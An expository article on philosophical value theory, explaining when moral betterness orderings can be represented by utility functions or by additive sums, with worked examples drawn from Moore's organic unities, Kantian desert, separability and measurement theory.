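# Non-additive moral value and values that no utility function can represent

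## What does it mean for a utility function to represent a moral view?

Value theory is the part of ethics that asks which states of affairs are better than others, and why. Philosophers have long disputed how the value of a whole depends on the values of its parts. The simplest view is that value adds up, so a life or a whole world is exactly as good as the sum of the goods and bads in it. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore rejected this view in 1903, arguing that there are "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Philosophers have since proposed many candidates. For example, pleasure is usually good, but pleasure at someone else's pain seems to make matters worse.

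Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for the options the person prefers. Some philosophers have borrowed this device for moral value, giving higher numbers to better outcomes. John Broome (2009), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, recommends utility theory for analysing the structure of betterness.

Moral value can fail to add up, as Moore held, and a utility function can still capture it, because a utility function does not have to add anything. There are moral views that no utility function can represent, but this is because they give one value absolute priority over another, leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or rank outcomes in a circle.

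### Betterness orderings

An outcome is a way things could turn out, specified in every respect that matters on the moral view in question, such as how happy people are, what sort of people they are, and what they have done to each other. Possibilities that differ only in morally irrelevant details count as the same outcome.

A moral view's betterness ordering is its ranking of outcomes by the relation "at least as good as". Outcome x is better than y if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

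To count as an ordering, the relation must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Nebel (2023) describes an ordering as a ranking of all the alternatives, possibly with ties. Completeness allows two outcomes to be equally good, but it rules out pairs where neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good.

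Transitivity describes people's unreflective judgments poorly, even though it sounds trivial and people who learn that they have violated it tend to be embarrassed and change their answers. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, report on a questionnaire with 36 questions, each asking people to compare two of nine holiday packages. Only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity. A quarter of the respondents were inconsistent about a trio in which two of the packages differed only in the order their features were listed. An ordering therefore describes a moral view after someone has made its verdicts consistent, and we should not expect to find one in people's unreflective intuitions.

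The philosopher Graham Oddie drew a simple example of a moral ordering from Kant, and Brown (2020) uses it in *The Significance of Value Additivity* to test claims about addition. It concerns one person, who is either virtuous or vicious and either happy or unhappy. It is better for the person to be happy if they are virtuous, and unhappy if they are vicious. Oddie suggests that Kant's full ranking, from best to worst, would be: virtuous and happy, virtuous and unhappy, vicious and unhappy, vicious and happy.

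### From rankings to numbers

A utility function assigns one real number to each outcome. The function u represents a betterness ordering if, for every pair of outcomes x and y,

u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x is at least as good as y.

An ordering is representable if at least one such function exists, whatever its form. Because the condition is an "if and only if", better outcomes get strictly higher numbers and equally good outcomes get the same number. A representable ordering must also be complete and transitive, because it matches the order of some real numbers. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

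With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are also enough. We can score each outcome by the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x scores at least as high as y. If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is at least as good as x, and by transitivity y is at least as good as everything x is at least as good as. The score of y also counts y itself, which the score of x does not, so y scores strictly higher. In the Kantian example, the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

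Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same result in stages. They assign 1 to the worst outcomes, set those aside, assign 2 to the worst of the rest, and continue until none remain. They illustrate it with a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns. One customer always prefers a row further back and, within a row, prefers seats further to the left, nearer the exit. Row has absolute priority over column, yet the formula 50 × row − column + 1 ranks all 2,000 seats correctly, from 1 at the right-hand end of the front row to 2,000 at the left-hand end of the back row. Absolute priority can rule out a utility function only when there are more outcomes than even an infinite list could hold.

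Neither proof depends on what the outcomes are or why one is better than another. Anyone who thinks that no utility function can represent a moral ranking of finitely many outcomes must therefore claim that the ranking is incomplete or intransitive, not just that it involves organic unities.

Counting breaks down when there are infinitely many outcomes, since two outcomes of different value may each be better than infinitely many others. Another construction works if the set is countable, which means that a list (first, second, third and so on) can include every outcome at some finite place. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables*, set it out. The first outcome on the list gets 0. Each later one gets its number by comparison with those before it:

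- If it is exactly as good as an earlier outcome, it gets the same number.
- If it is better than all of them, it gets the highest number so far plus 1.
- If it is worse than all of them, it gets the lowest number so far minus 1.
- Otherwise it gets the number midway between its nearest neighbours above and below.

Suppose the second outcome on the list is better than the first, the third falls between those two, the fourth falls between the third and the second, and the fifth is worse than all the others. The five outcomes then get the numbers 0, 1, ½, ¾ and −1, in that order. There is a real number between any two different real numbers, so each new outcome can be given a number without changing the earlier ones. Every outcome has a finite place on the list, so any two outcomes are correctly ordered once the later one has its number.

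A weighted count also works if the list of outcomes is infinite. The nth outcome on the list gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and each outcome's score is the total weight of the outcomes it is at least as good as. The weights never add up to more than 1, so every score is finite, and the proof for the finite case still works with weights in place of counts.

A countable set can include every outcome that someone could describe in a finite English text of any length. A continuum, such as every exact level of happiness between 0 and 1, is too big to list, and some complete and transitive rankings of a continuum have no utility function.

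### What the numbers leave open

Once one function represents an ordering, endless others do as well. Take any increasing function f, that is, one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. Then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so f(u) represents whatever u represents. Four sets of numbers for the Kantian ordering, the last of them arbitrary, make the point:

| Outcome | Score by counting | Brown's numbers | Brown's numbers minus their mean | Arbitrary numbers |
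|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 | −1 | 4.9 |
| Vicious and happy | 1 | 0 | −3 | −70 |

Every column represents the ordering, but that is all the columns have in common. With 6 and 4, the best outcome looks one and a half times as good as the second best. With 3 and 1, it looks three times as good, and in the last column, 200 times as good. Rast (2024), in *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?*, describes such numbers as lying on an ordinal scale, where only their order carries information.

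Stronger scales carry more information than an ordering. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, lets us compare differences, although its zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as one for height, has a fixed zero, so we can also say that one person is twice as tall as another. A philosopher may be right that one outcome is much better than another, or twice as good, but the ordering alone can't establish this.

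So a utility function need not measure amounts of goodness, let alone welfare or pleasure. The word "utility" can obscure this. Broome (1991) points out in *Utility* that the word means usefulness in plain English, and that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists later gave it a technical meaning, the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, but also kept using it for wellbeing. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome blames this double use for serious mistakes in economics and philosophy, and wants people to stop using the word for wellbeing.

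The Kantian ordering shows how much the two meanings can differ. Brown assigns a utility of 2 to a vicious person's unhappiness and 0 to the same person's happiness, so utility rises as that person's wellbeing falls. A moral view can also have a utility function without being utilitarian. Utilitarianism says that the value of an outcome is the sum of people's wellbeing, but a committed retributivist can have a utility function too.

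### Three claims that share a name

"Ethics has a utility function" can mean several things. The weakest is that the betterness ordering is representable, meaning that some function, whatever its shape, reproduces that ordering.

Additivity is a stronger claim. A factor is one respect in which outcomes vary, such as a person's welfare or a person's virtue. An ordering is additive if some utility function represents it as a sum of one term per factor or part. Where the factors are the wellbeings w₁ to wₙ of n people, Broome writes the form as

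v(w) = v₁(w₁) + v₂(w₂) + … + vₙ(wₙ).

The word "some" matters in that definition because every additive ordering also has representations that are not sums. Suppose two people have positive wellbeings w₁ and w₂, and the value of an outcome is the product w₁ × w₂. The resulting ordering is additive, because log w₁ + log w₂ puts all the outcomes in the same order. So a formula that multiplies wellbeings is not enough to show that an ordering is non-additive. To show that, one has to show that no utility function for the ordering is a sum.

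A utility function in expected-utility form values a gamble as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. This removes most of the freedom to renumber outcomes, because renumbering can change how gambles rank. In Brown's numbers, an even chance of the best and worst Kantian outcomes averages 3, less than the 4 for "virtuous and unhappy". Squaring all the numbers keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the gamble now averages 18 and "virtuous and unhappy" gets 16, so the gamble ranks higher. Even a scale that handles gambles correctly may not measure anything of moral importance. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes with approval.

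### Why virtue and happiness do not add up

The Kantian ordering is representable, as the table shows. To see whether it is additive in virtue and happiness, suppose that some number f for character and some number g for happiness always add up to a total that gives the right order. Then:

1. Virtuous and happy is better than virtuous and unhappy, so f(virtuous) + g(happy) > f(virtuous) + g(unhappy), and therefore g(happy) > g(unhappy).
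2. Vicious and unhappy is better than vicious and happy, so f(vicious) + g(unhappy) > f(vicious) + g(happy), and therefore g(unhappy) > g(happy).

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no such sum exists. The proof uses only the order of the outcomes, not their numbers, so assigning different numbers in the same order would not help. It also doesn't depend on how virtuous outcomes compare with vicious ones, so the result holds for anyone who accepts the two Kantian judgments about happiness.

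A formula can still give the utilities. Let V be 1 for a virtuous person and 0 for a vicious one, and let H be 1 for a happy person and 0 for an unhappy one. Then 2 + 2V − 2H + 4VH is 6 for a virtuous, happy person, 4 for a virtuous, unhappy one, 2 for a vicious, unhappy one and 0 for a vicious, happy one. Happiness on its own subtracts 2, and the last term, which depends on both factors, adds 4 if the happy person is also virtuous.

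Rankings that no sum can represent also occur outside ethics. In an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, someone choosing an apartment prefers five rooms on floor 12 to four rooms on floor 20, four rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 12, and two rooms on floor 20 to five rooms on floor 5. If each apartment's utility were a number for its rooms plus a number for its floor, the three preferred apartments would have a higher total utility than the three rejected ones. But both totals add the same six numbers, for five, four and two rooms and for floors 5, 12 and 20. A utility function can represent these preferences, but it cannot be a sum over rooms and floors.

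Whether an ordering is additive also depends on which factors are added. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz suspects that the Kantian example hides a further value, people getting what they deserve. If desert is satisfied when a virtuous person is happy or a vicious person is unhappy, then assigning 4 to virtue and 2 to satisfied desert reproduces the values 6, 4, 2 and 0. Brown, following Oddie, confirms that a sum over virtue and desert can represent the ordering, although a sum over virtue and happiness cannot. It is debatable whether desert is a genuine part of the outcome or only a name for how virtue and happiness fit together, but a utility function represents the ordering in either case.

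For any moral view, it helps to ask first whether any utility function represents its betterness ordering and then, if one does, what form the function can take and over which factors.

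## When can the value of a whole be written as a sum over its parts?

If two outcomes have the same level of some factor, that factor adds the same amount to both sums, so it cannot affect which is larger. An additive ordering must therefore be separable, meaning that the ranking of outcomes that differ only in some factors never depends on the fixed levels of the others. The Kantian ordering of virtue and happiness is not separable, because extra happiness makes the outcome better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious.

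*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives a formal definition. Choose any group of factors, and write (x, z) for the outcome that takes its levels from x for the factors in the group and from z for the rest. An ordering is separable if, for every group and all x, y, z and z′,

(x, z) is better than (y, z) if and only if (x, z′) is better than (y, z′).

The definition covers groups of factors because the ranking of combinations can flip depending on the other factors, even when more of any single factor is never worse. In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, Bergstrom describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle if she has none.

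Separability is a property of the ordering, so a formula's appearance can be misleading. Taking logarithms turned the product of two people's wellbeings into a sum, and it also works for Bergstrom's formula 1 + x + y + xy. The formula equals (1 + x)(1 + y), so for positive x and y it gives the same ranking as the sum log(1 + x) + log(1 + y), despite the xy term. This method requires the factors to be positive. If y can be negative, raising x sometimes lowers the product xy, and the ordering is no longer separable.

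### A separable ranking with no sum

Separability is necessary for additivity, but it is not sufficient. Suppose a moral view ranks lives by achievement and enjoyment, with three levels of each, and the following numbers give its ranking:

| | Low enjoyment | Medium enjoyment | High enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium achievement | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| High achievement | 4 | 6 | 8 |

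Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom. More enjoyment is better at every level of achievement, and more achievement is better at every level of enjoyment, so the ordering is separable. Now suppose we can assign a number f to each level of achievement and a number g to each level of enjoyment so that the sums f + g always give the right order.

1. Low achievement with medium enjoyment (2) is better than medium achievement with low enjoyment (1), so f(low) + g(medium) > f(medium) + g(low).
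2. Medium achievement with high enjoyment (7) is better than high achievement with medium enjoyment (6), so f(medium) + g(high) > f(high) + g(medium).
3. Add the two inequalities. Both f(medium) and g(medium) appear on each side and cancel, which leaves f(low) + g(high) > f(high) + g(low).

By step 3, low achievement with high enjoyment must be better than high achievement with low enjoyment. But the table gives these lives values of 3 and 4, respectively, so no sum fits. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation, which requires that whenever two comparisons cancel in this way, the remaining comparison also holds. The table is itself a utility function, so a utility function can represent the ordering, though an additive one cannot.

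The problem can also arise with more than three levels. Bergstrom considers the formula x + y + xy², where x and y can be any amounts from zero up and more of either is always better. It gives 3 to both (1, 1) and (3, 0), and 17 to both (3, 2) and (8, 1). If a sum represented this ordering, we could add the two equalities and cancel the shared terms, which would make (1, 2) exactly as good as (8, 0). But the formula gives them 7 and 8, so no sum represents the ordering.

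For smooth formulas, Bergstrom offers a quicker test. If the ordering is additive, the logarithm of the ratio of the slope in x to the slope in y must split into a part that depends only on x plus a part that depends only on y. For (1 + x)(1 + y), this logarithm is log(1 + y) − log(1 + x), which splits. For x + y + xy², it is log(1 + y²) − log(1 + 2xy), which does not split because log(1 + 2xy) cannot be separated in this way.

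### How a third factor helps

Separability has much stronger consequences when a third factor matters. Suppose friendship also matters on this view, the table holds at every level of friendship, and going from few friends to many is exactly as good as going from low to medium achievement. We can write each life as (achievement, enjoyment, friends).

1. By the table, (low, medium, few) is better than (medium, low, few). The second life is exactly as good as (low, low, many), so (low, medium, few) is better than (low, low, many).
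2. Both of these lives have low achievement. By separability we can raise it to high in both, so (high, medium, few) is better than (high, low, many).
3. By the table, (medium, high, few) is better than (high, medium, few), and it is exactly as good as (low, high, many). So (low, high, many) is better than (high, medium, few), and therefore better than (high, low, many).
4. The table ranks these last two lives the other way round.

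So a separable view that allows this exact exchange between friendship and achievement is inconsistent with the table. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) similarly derives the cancellation condition from separability, using an extra factor to transfer a trade-off from one comparison to another. With only two factors, no extra factor is available, and *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes that one must assume a cancellation condition separately.

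### The additive representation theorem

The general result concerns complete and transitive orderings in which at least three factors matter. A factor matters if changing it alone sometimes makes an outcome better. Suppose each factor varies without gaps, as a length does, and the ordering is continuous, meaning that if one outcome is better than another, every outcome close enough to the first is also better than the second. Then the ordering is additive if and only if it is separable. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker 1988) proves the theorem in this form. With exactly two factors, the ordering must also satisfy a cancellation condition.

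Separability lets us cancel whatever two outcomes share. Continuity and the absence of gaps ensure that the exact exchanges used in the friendship argument exist. If one level of friendship is too little to make up for a loss of achievement and another is more than enough, some level in between makes up for it exactly.

Exact exchanges also let us build a scale. We choose a small improvement in achievement as the unit and find the improvement in enjoyment that is exactly as good. Starting from that new level of enjoyment, we find the next improvement that is worth the same, and so on. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare such a series of equal steps, a "standard sequence", to the centimetre marks on a ruler. We can then number the steps in each factor and add the numbers. The cancellation conditions ensure that different ways of counting agree.

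The scale can cover every outcome only if enough equal steps add up to any difference, however large. This is the Archimedean condition, and absolute priority can violate it. If the slightest gain in virtue outweighs any gain in happiness, the ordering is separable, but no number of steps in happiness adds up to one step in virtue. Fishburn shows that finite rankings with absolute priorities among factors can still be written as sums. The cinema formula, 50 × row − column + 1, is an example, since it adds a term for the row to a term for the column.

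The economist Gerard Debreu proved the first general version of the theorem in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reissued 2013). His proof uses a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. In 1968 W. M. Gorman showed that we need not check every group of factors for separability. Roughly, if two overlapping groups are separable, then so are their union, their overlap and the part of each that lies outside the overlap.

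In 1971, David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky replaced continuity with two algebraic conditions, the Archimedean condition and "restricted solvability", which requires that if one level is too low for an exact exchange and another is too high, some level between them makes the exchange exact. Wakker reports that their conditions hold wherever Debreu's do, and in some other cases. Wakker himself proved that the resulting sum is continuous whenever the ordering is.

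Wakker warns that continuity and solvability can have observable consequences when combined with other conditions, so they are not purely technical assumptions. They also have moral content, since they rule out some absolute priorities and require exact trade-offs. Some factors vary only in steps, such as whether a promise is kept or how many people are in a population. Gonzales gives an example in which only two factors can be adjusted to restore a tie, and separability does not imply the cancellation condition. So someone who argues from separability to additivity must also defend the assumption that the factors are rich enough.

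### What the sum measures

When the theorem applies, the terms of the sum are nearly unique. If u₁ to uₙ are the terms of one sum that represents the ordering, then, as Fishburn states, the terms of any other such sum have the form

vᵢ = a·uᵢ + bᵢ,

where a is a positive number common to all the factors and each bᵢ can be any number at all. We can move the zero point of the achievement scale without touching the enjoyment scale. But if we double the unit for achievement, we must double it for enjoyment too, or the trade-offs between them will change.

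Bergstrom has a short proof for smooth functions that rise in every factor. If the sums U and V represent the same ordering, then V = F(U) for some increasing function F. Differentiating both sides with respect to one factor and then another makes the left side zero, because no term of V contains both factors. The right side becomes F″(U) times the slopes of two of U's terms. Since those slopes are positive, F″ must be zero, so F is a straight line.

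An additive ordering of this kind therefore supports claims that an ordering alone cannot, such as that one improvement in achievement is worth twice as much as another in exchange for enjoyment. But the sum may not measure how much better one outcome is than another. If four outcomes have totals of 0, 2.1, 4 and 6, the step from 0 to 2.1 is larger than the step from 4 to 6. Squaring the totals keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the first step becomes 4.41 and the second becomes 20. The squared totals are no longer a sum over the factors, but they represent the ordering equally well, so we would need a further argument to prefer the sum as a measure of goodness.

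A ranking over finite sets may not determine the terms of the sum, even up to a common unit and a free choice of zero point for each term. For example, the Kantian ordering is additive over virtue and desert with weights of 4 and 2, but weights of 10 and 1 give the same ranking. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when finite rankings do determine the terms to that extent.

### Finite sets need more conditions

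With finitely many outcomes, separability can fall short even if there are many factors. Take five goods, A to E, each either present or absent, with values of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and rank bundles of them by total value. Leaving aside goods that two bundles share, there are exactly four ties. Now break each tie in favour of the bundle on the left:

| Total before breaking the tie | Better bundle | Worse bundle |
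|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, C | D |
| 7 | A, D | B, C |
| 11 | C, D | A, E |
| 12 | B, E | A, C, D |

If we break the ties in the same way when both bundles gain a further good, the resulting ranking of all 32 bundles is complete, transitive and separable. But the four better bundles together contain A, C and D twice each and B and E once each, and so do the four worse ones. The two groups have the same combined total whatever values we give the goods, so the better bundle cannot have the higher total in all four pairs, and no sum represents the ranking. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published the first example of this kind in 1959, in a paper on probability.

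Dana Scott proved in 1964 that a complete ranking of a finite set is additive unless there is a list of comparisons, at least one of them strict, in which every level of every factor appears equally often on both sides. The proof uses a theorem of linear algebra that a finite system of linear inequalities either has a solution or can be combined to give a contradiction. Fishburn notes that no fixed list length is enough for all finite sets, and Wakker complains that the infinite series of conditions gives no straightforward way to test for additivity.

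A computer can still settle any particular case by searching for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. Mallows and Vanderbei, in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, did this for tables without ties in which every row and column rises. If one factor has only two levels, a sum always fits. A sum fits 36 of the 42 possible three-by-three rankings, and the achievement and enjoyment table is one of the six exceptions. The share falls as the tables grow, to 295 of the 462 three-by-four rankings and 6,660 of the 24,024 four-by-four ones. Three-by-six tables turned up eight new patterns that rule out a sum, not counting reversals, after Mallows and Vanderbei had hoped their list was complete. So on coarse scales, the fact that more of each factor is always better is weak evidence for additivity.

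### Interaction terms

When no sum over single factors fits, we can add terms for combinations. Any real-valued function of finitely many yes-or-no factors equals a constant plus terms for single factors, pairs, triples and so on. For three factors A, B and C, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, the formula is

u = c₀ + c₁A + c₂B + c₃C + c₁₂AB + c₁₃AC + c₂₃BC + c₁₂₃ABC.

We can find the coefficients one at a time. The constant is the value when all three factors are absent. The coefficient for a single factor is the change from that constant when only that factor is present. The coefficient for a pair is the value when only those two factors are present, minus the constant and their two single terms. The triple coefficient is the value when all three are present, minus all the other terms. Each outcome adds one new coefficient, so there is always a solution. The same procedure works for any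 finite number of factors, but ten factors give 1,024 outcomes and up to 1,024 terms.

The formula for Brown's virtue-and-happiness numbers, 2 + 2V − 2H + 4VH, has this form. Its pair term of 4 measures how much the effect of happiness depends on character. Happiness lowers the value by 2 for a vicious person and raises it by 2 for a virtuous one, a difference of 4. The pair term also measures how much the effect of virtue depends on happiness, since virtue adds 6 for a happy person and 2 for an unhappy one, also a difference of 4.

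The size of the pair term depends on which utility function we use. If we score the four outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the pair term is 2. But it is positive for every utility function that represents the Kantian ordering, because happiness always raises the number for a virtuous person and lowers it for a vicious one. Other pair terms disappear when we renumber the outcomes while keeping their order. If one factor multiplies value by 2 and another multiplies it by 3, the four values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the pair term is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. If we replace these values with their logarithms, the pair term is zero. An interaction term in a formula is therefore evidence against additivity only if no such renumbering can remove it.

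The single terms need equally careful interpretation. Suppose we write v = 1 for virtuous and −1 for vicious, and h = 1 for happy and −1 for unhappy. Brown's numbers are now 3 + 2v + vh, and happiness has no term of its own. In the earlier formula, its coefficient of −2 was the change in value when a vicious person is happy rather than unhappy. Here, its coefficient reflects the average effect over virtuous and vicious people, which is zero. Both formulas are correct, so it is a mistake to read either coefficient as the value that happiness has "in itself".

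### Additive over which factors?

Any utility function can be written as a sum if we include enough interaction terms, or if we treat the whole outcome as a single factor, so that the sum has one term. Calling an ordering additive is therefore informative only if we say which factors we are adding over. In economics, for example, *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025) counts a person's trading relationships as factors alongside the goods the person consumes, and applies the additive theorem to the longer list.

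Even utilitarianism, the standard example of an additive view, is additive only under some descriptions of outcomes. It is additive if we describe an outcome by listing each person's wellbeing, with zero for people who never exist. It is not additive if we describe the outcome by its population size and average wellbeing. Ten people are better than five if the average is 1 (totals of 10 and 5), but worse if the average is −1 (totals of −10 and −5). Because the ranking of population sizes depends on the average, the ordering is not separable in these two factors, and no sum of one term for size and one for average can represent it.

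## Do organic unities prevent value from being measured?

Factors can vary independently, so we can describe an outcome by giving the level of each one. Moore was interested in the parts that make up a whole, which are slightly different from factors. He introduces organic unities in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903).

Moore's first example is the experience of seeing something beautiful, which he thinks has great value. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees, he thinks, has little or none. The value of consciousness does not explain the difference, because people are also conscious when they look at dull things, and those experiences may be worth nothing. So most of the value must come from the combination of consciousness and the beautiful object.

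This argument works only if consciousness has the same value in both experiences. Moore believed it does, because he thought a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he held that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on the properties it has apart from its relations to other things, though he did not say so explicitly until 1922. To find a thing's intrinsic value, he asked whether a universe containing only that thing would be good.

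### The standard cases

The best-known case is pleasure in another person's pain. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his book, Moore argues that cruelty is bad in itself and not only in its effects. He thinks cruel enjoyment is just as hateful if the pain is imaginary, so on his view it isn't bad merely because the victim's pain outweighs the pleasure. He also thinks that, for the same amount of pain, things are worse the more the cruel person enjoys it. If the pleasure added value and the pain subtracted it, more enjoyment would make things better.

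Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, supposes that John's pleasure is worth 5, that John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, and that no other part has any value. In Moore's terms, −10 is the value "on the whole", and the value "as a whole", which comes from the combination alone, is −15. The −15 acts as an interaction term. To fit Moore's judgment about enjoyment, its size must grow faster than the pleasure. If a pleasure of strength p is worth p and the combination is worth −3p, the total is −2p, so doubling John's pleasure from 5 to 10 lowers the total from −10 to −20.

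The philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished organic unities from "mere sums", in which good and bad parts are weighed against each other. In his terms, the goodness of John's pleasure is "defeated" rather than outweighed, because no part of the whole is bad enough to balance it.

Compassion is the reverse case. It hurts to share someone's pain, but many philosophers think a painful response to suffering is better than no response. In *The Ideal*, Moore counts compassion among the "mixed goods", good wholes that essentially include something evil or ugly. But he thinks real suffering always makes the total bad, so he does not conclude that we should want people to suffer so that others can pity them. In his view, the ideal world would therefore contain compassion only for imaginary suffering, such as King Lear's.

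Moore also discusses retributive punishment, which combines two evils, wickedness and pain. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10 and the wrongdoer's pain −6, but the two together are worth −5. The combination then adds 11. The result is still bad, but less bad than either evil alone, so adding the pain has improved matters. You don't have to be a retributivist to accept a weaker version of the example. If Alf and Beth have committed similar crimes, it seems worse to punish Alf for Beth's crime than for his own.

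The order of good and bad in a life may matter too. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes the view that a life whose days get steadily better is better than one whose days get steadily worse, even if the days have the same total value. Critics reply that an upward trend usually has good effects, which may explain our intuitions.

Even if the order of days in a life matters in itself, the ranking of lives may still be additive. Suppose five days have values of 1 to 5, and we multiply each day's value by its position in the life. The rising life scores 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55, and the falling one scores 5 + 8 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 35. These lives are organic unities in Moore's sense, because their value is not the sum of what the days are worth in isolation. But the ranking is additive in the sense of the representation theorem, because each score is a sum of one term per day.

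Other views about order do rule out a sum. Suppose a life is worth the total of its days plus 2 for each day that is better than the day before. Compare two ways for the first two days to go, (3, 3) and (1, 4):

| Value of the third day | Life starting 3, 3 | Life starting 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 4 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9 + 2 = 11 |

Which start is better depends on the third day, so the ordering is not separable. No sum over days represents it, but the rule for scoring lives is still a utility function.

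### Two explanations of the same totals

Thomas Hurka distinguishes two explanations of organic unities. In Moore's version, the parts keep their values and the whole adds or subtracts some value of its own. In the other version, called conditionalism and defended by Christine Korsgaard, the parts change their values when they enter the whole, so the whole adds no further value. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also argues that intrinsic value can vary with context.

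Zimmerman's numbers fit both explanations:

| Case | Value of the pleasure | Value from the combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent pleasure, on either view | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Malicious pleasure, on Moore's view | 5 | −15 | −10 |
| Malicious pleasure, if parts change value | −10 | 0 | −10 |

We can always translate between the two accounts. To get from Moore's account to the other, we add the value of the combination to the value of one of the parts. To get back, we return that part to the value it has in isolation and assign the difference to the whole. As Hurka concluded, the two accounts can always agree about overall value. When they do, they give the same betterness ordering, so the same utility functions represent it.

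Moore and the conditionalists disagree about where the badness lies. Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, asks why a conditionalist should say that the pleasure becomes bad rather than that the pain becomes worse. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the badness to the combination. He can also find out whether something is good by imagining it in isolation, a test that fails if its value changes with its surroundings.

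On the other side, Olson (2004) argues that Moore's view leads to "evaluative schizophrenia", because we would have to welcome John's pleasure as good while deploring the malicious pleasure that includes it. Olson also argues that conditionalism is the more economical theory. Campbell Brown argues in *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007) that it is the less economical one, because it multiplies the values that a single thing can have. Dancy and Brown each claim that their own view better preserves the link between values and reasons. None of these arguments requires us to change how we rank whole outcomes.

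Zimmerman offers a third explanation. The bare state of John's being pleased may not be good, bad or even neutral, because the description leaves out whether the pleasure is innocent or malicious. He calls such states "evaluatively inadequate". If the bare pleasure has no value, the whole contains no good part whose value has to disappear. He argues that this matches our attitudes, since there is nothing to celebrate when someone enjoys another's pain.

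Noah Lemos, who defends Moore's principle in *A Defense of Organic Unities*, objects that we surely prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain, even without further details. Zimmerman replies that we prefer it for the sake of the more specific states that make the two descriptions true. He admits that his proposal works less well for compassion, because the pain in compassion does seem bad. He suggests that another part of compassion, Jane's having an appropriate emotion, may balance the pain, but says he has no argument that it does. He also doubts that the dispute matters much, since the two sides usually agree about the value of the wholes.

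### When combining things reverses their order

Moore's definition of an organic unity presupposes that it makes sense to add values, and this is the point at issue. Erik Carlson proposes a definition that uses only comparisons. It concerns monotonicity, the condition that for any a, b and c,

a is better than b if and only if a together with c is better than b together with c.

On this definition, an organic unity is a whole that violates monotonicity. Chisholm's example about variety fits this definition well. Let a and c each be the contemplation of one of two exactly similar beautiful paintings, and let b be listening to a beautiful piece of music. Contemplating one painting may be slightly better than hearing the music. But hearing the music and contemplating a painting seems better than contemplating both paintings, so adding c to both a and b reverses their ranking.

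No additive measure can allow this, because c would add the same amount to both sides.

The new definition also excludes some cases that Moore's wrongly counts as organic unities. Suppose one good is worth 2, another 3, and the two together 6. Moore's definition makes this an organic unity because 6 is not the sum of 2 and 3. But if combining goods always multiplies their values, and all the values are above 1, taking logarithms makes them additive. Only a reversal like the one in Chisholm's example remains under every such change of scale.

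Conditionalists might try to rescue monotonicity by requiring it only within a single situation. If someone hears the music and sees one painting, conditionalists could say that the music has become more valuable than the other painting would be, so no reversal occurs. Carlson objects that this choice is arbitrary, because the painting's value might have risen instead. The crime example is harder for them to handle. Alf's and Beth's crimes are equally bad, but it is better to punish Beth for her own crime than for Alf's. To preserve monotonicity, conditionalists have to say that Beth's punishment makes her crime less bad than Alf's. A more natural explanation is that her guilt makes the punishment less bad, but then the reversal remains.

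They could also say that only things that actually happen have value. Then there would be no reversal to explain, because the two punishments never both happen. But we often compare things that cannot both happen, such as Cecil's being happy at noon and his being unhappy then. Giving up such comparisons would leave too few combinations in each situation to build an additive scale.

But Carlson has also argued that Moore's principle is compatible with additive measurement. A violation of monotonicity only rules out adding the values of the parts that produce it, so we can still add the values of larger units. If every malicious pleasure counts as a single unit worth −10 and every innocent pleasure as one worth 5, a world with two malicious pleasures and three innocent ones is worth −5. This works as long as the units themselves do not interact. Carlson thinks that goods that no amount of a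 lesser good can outweigh are a greater threat to additivity, and he argues that organic unities do not explain such goods.

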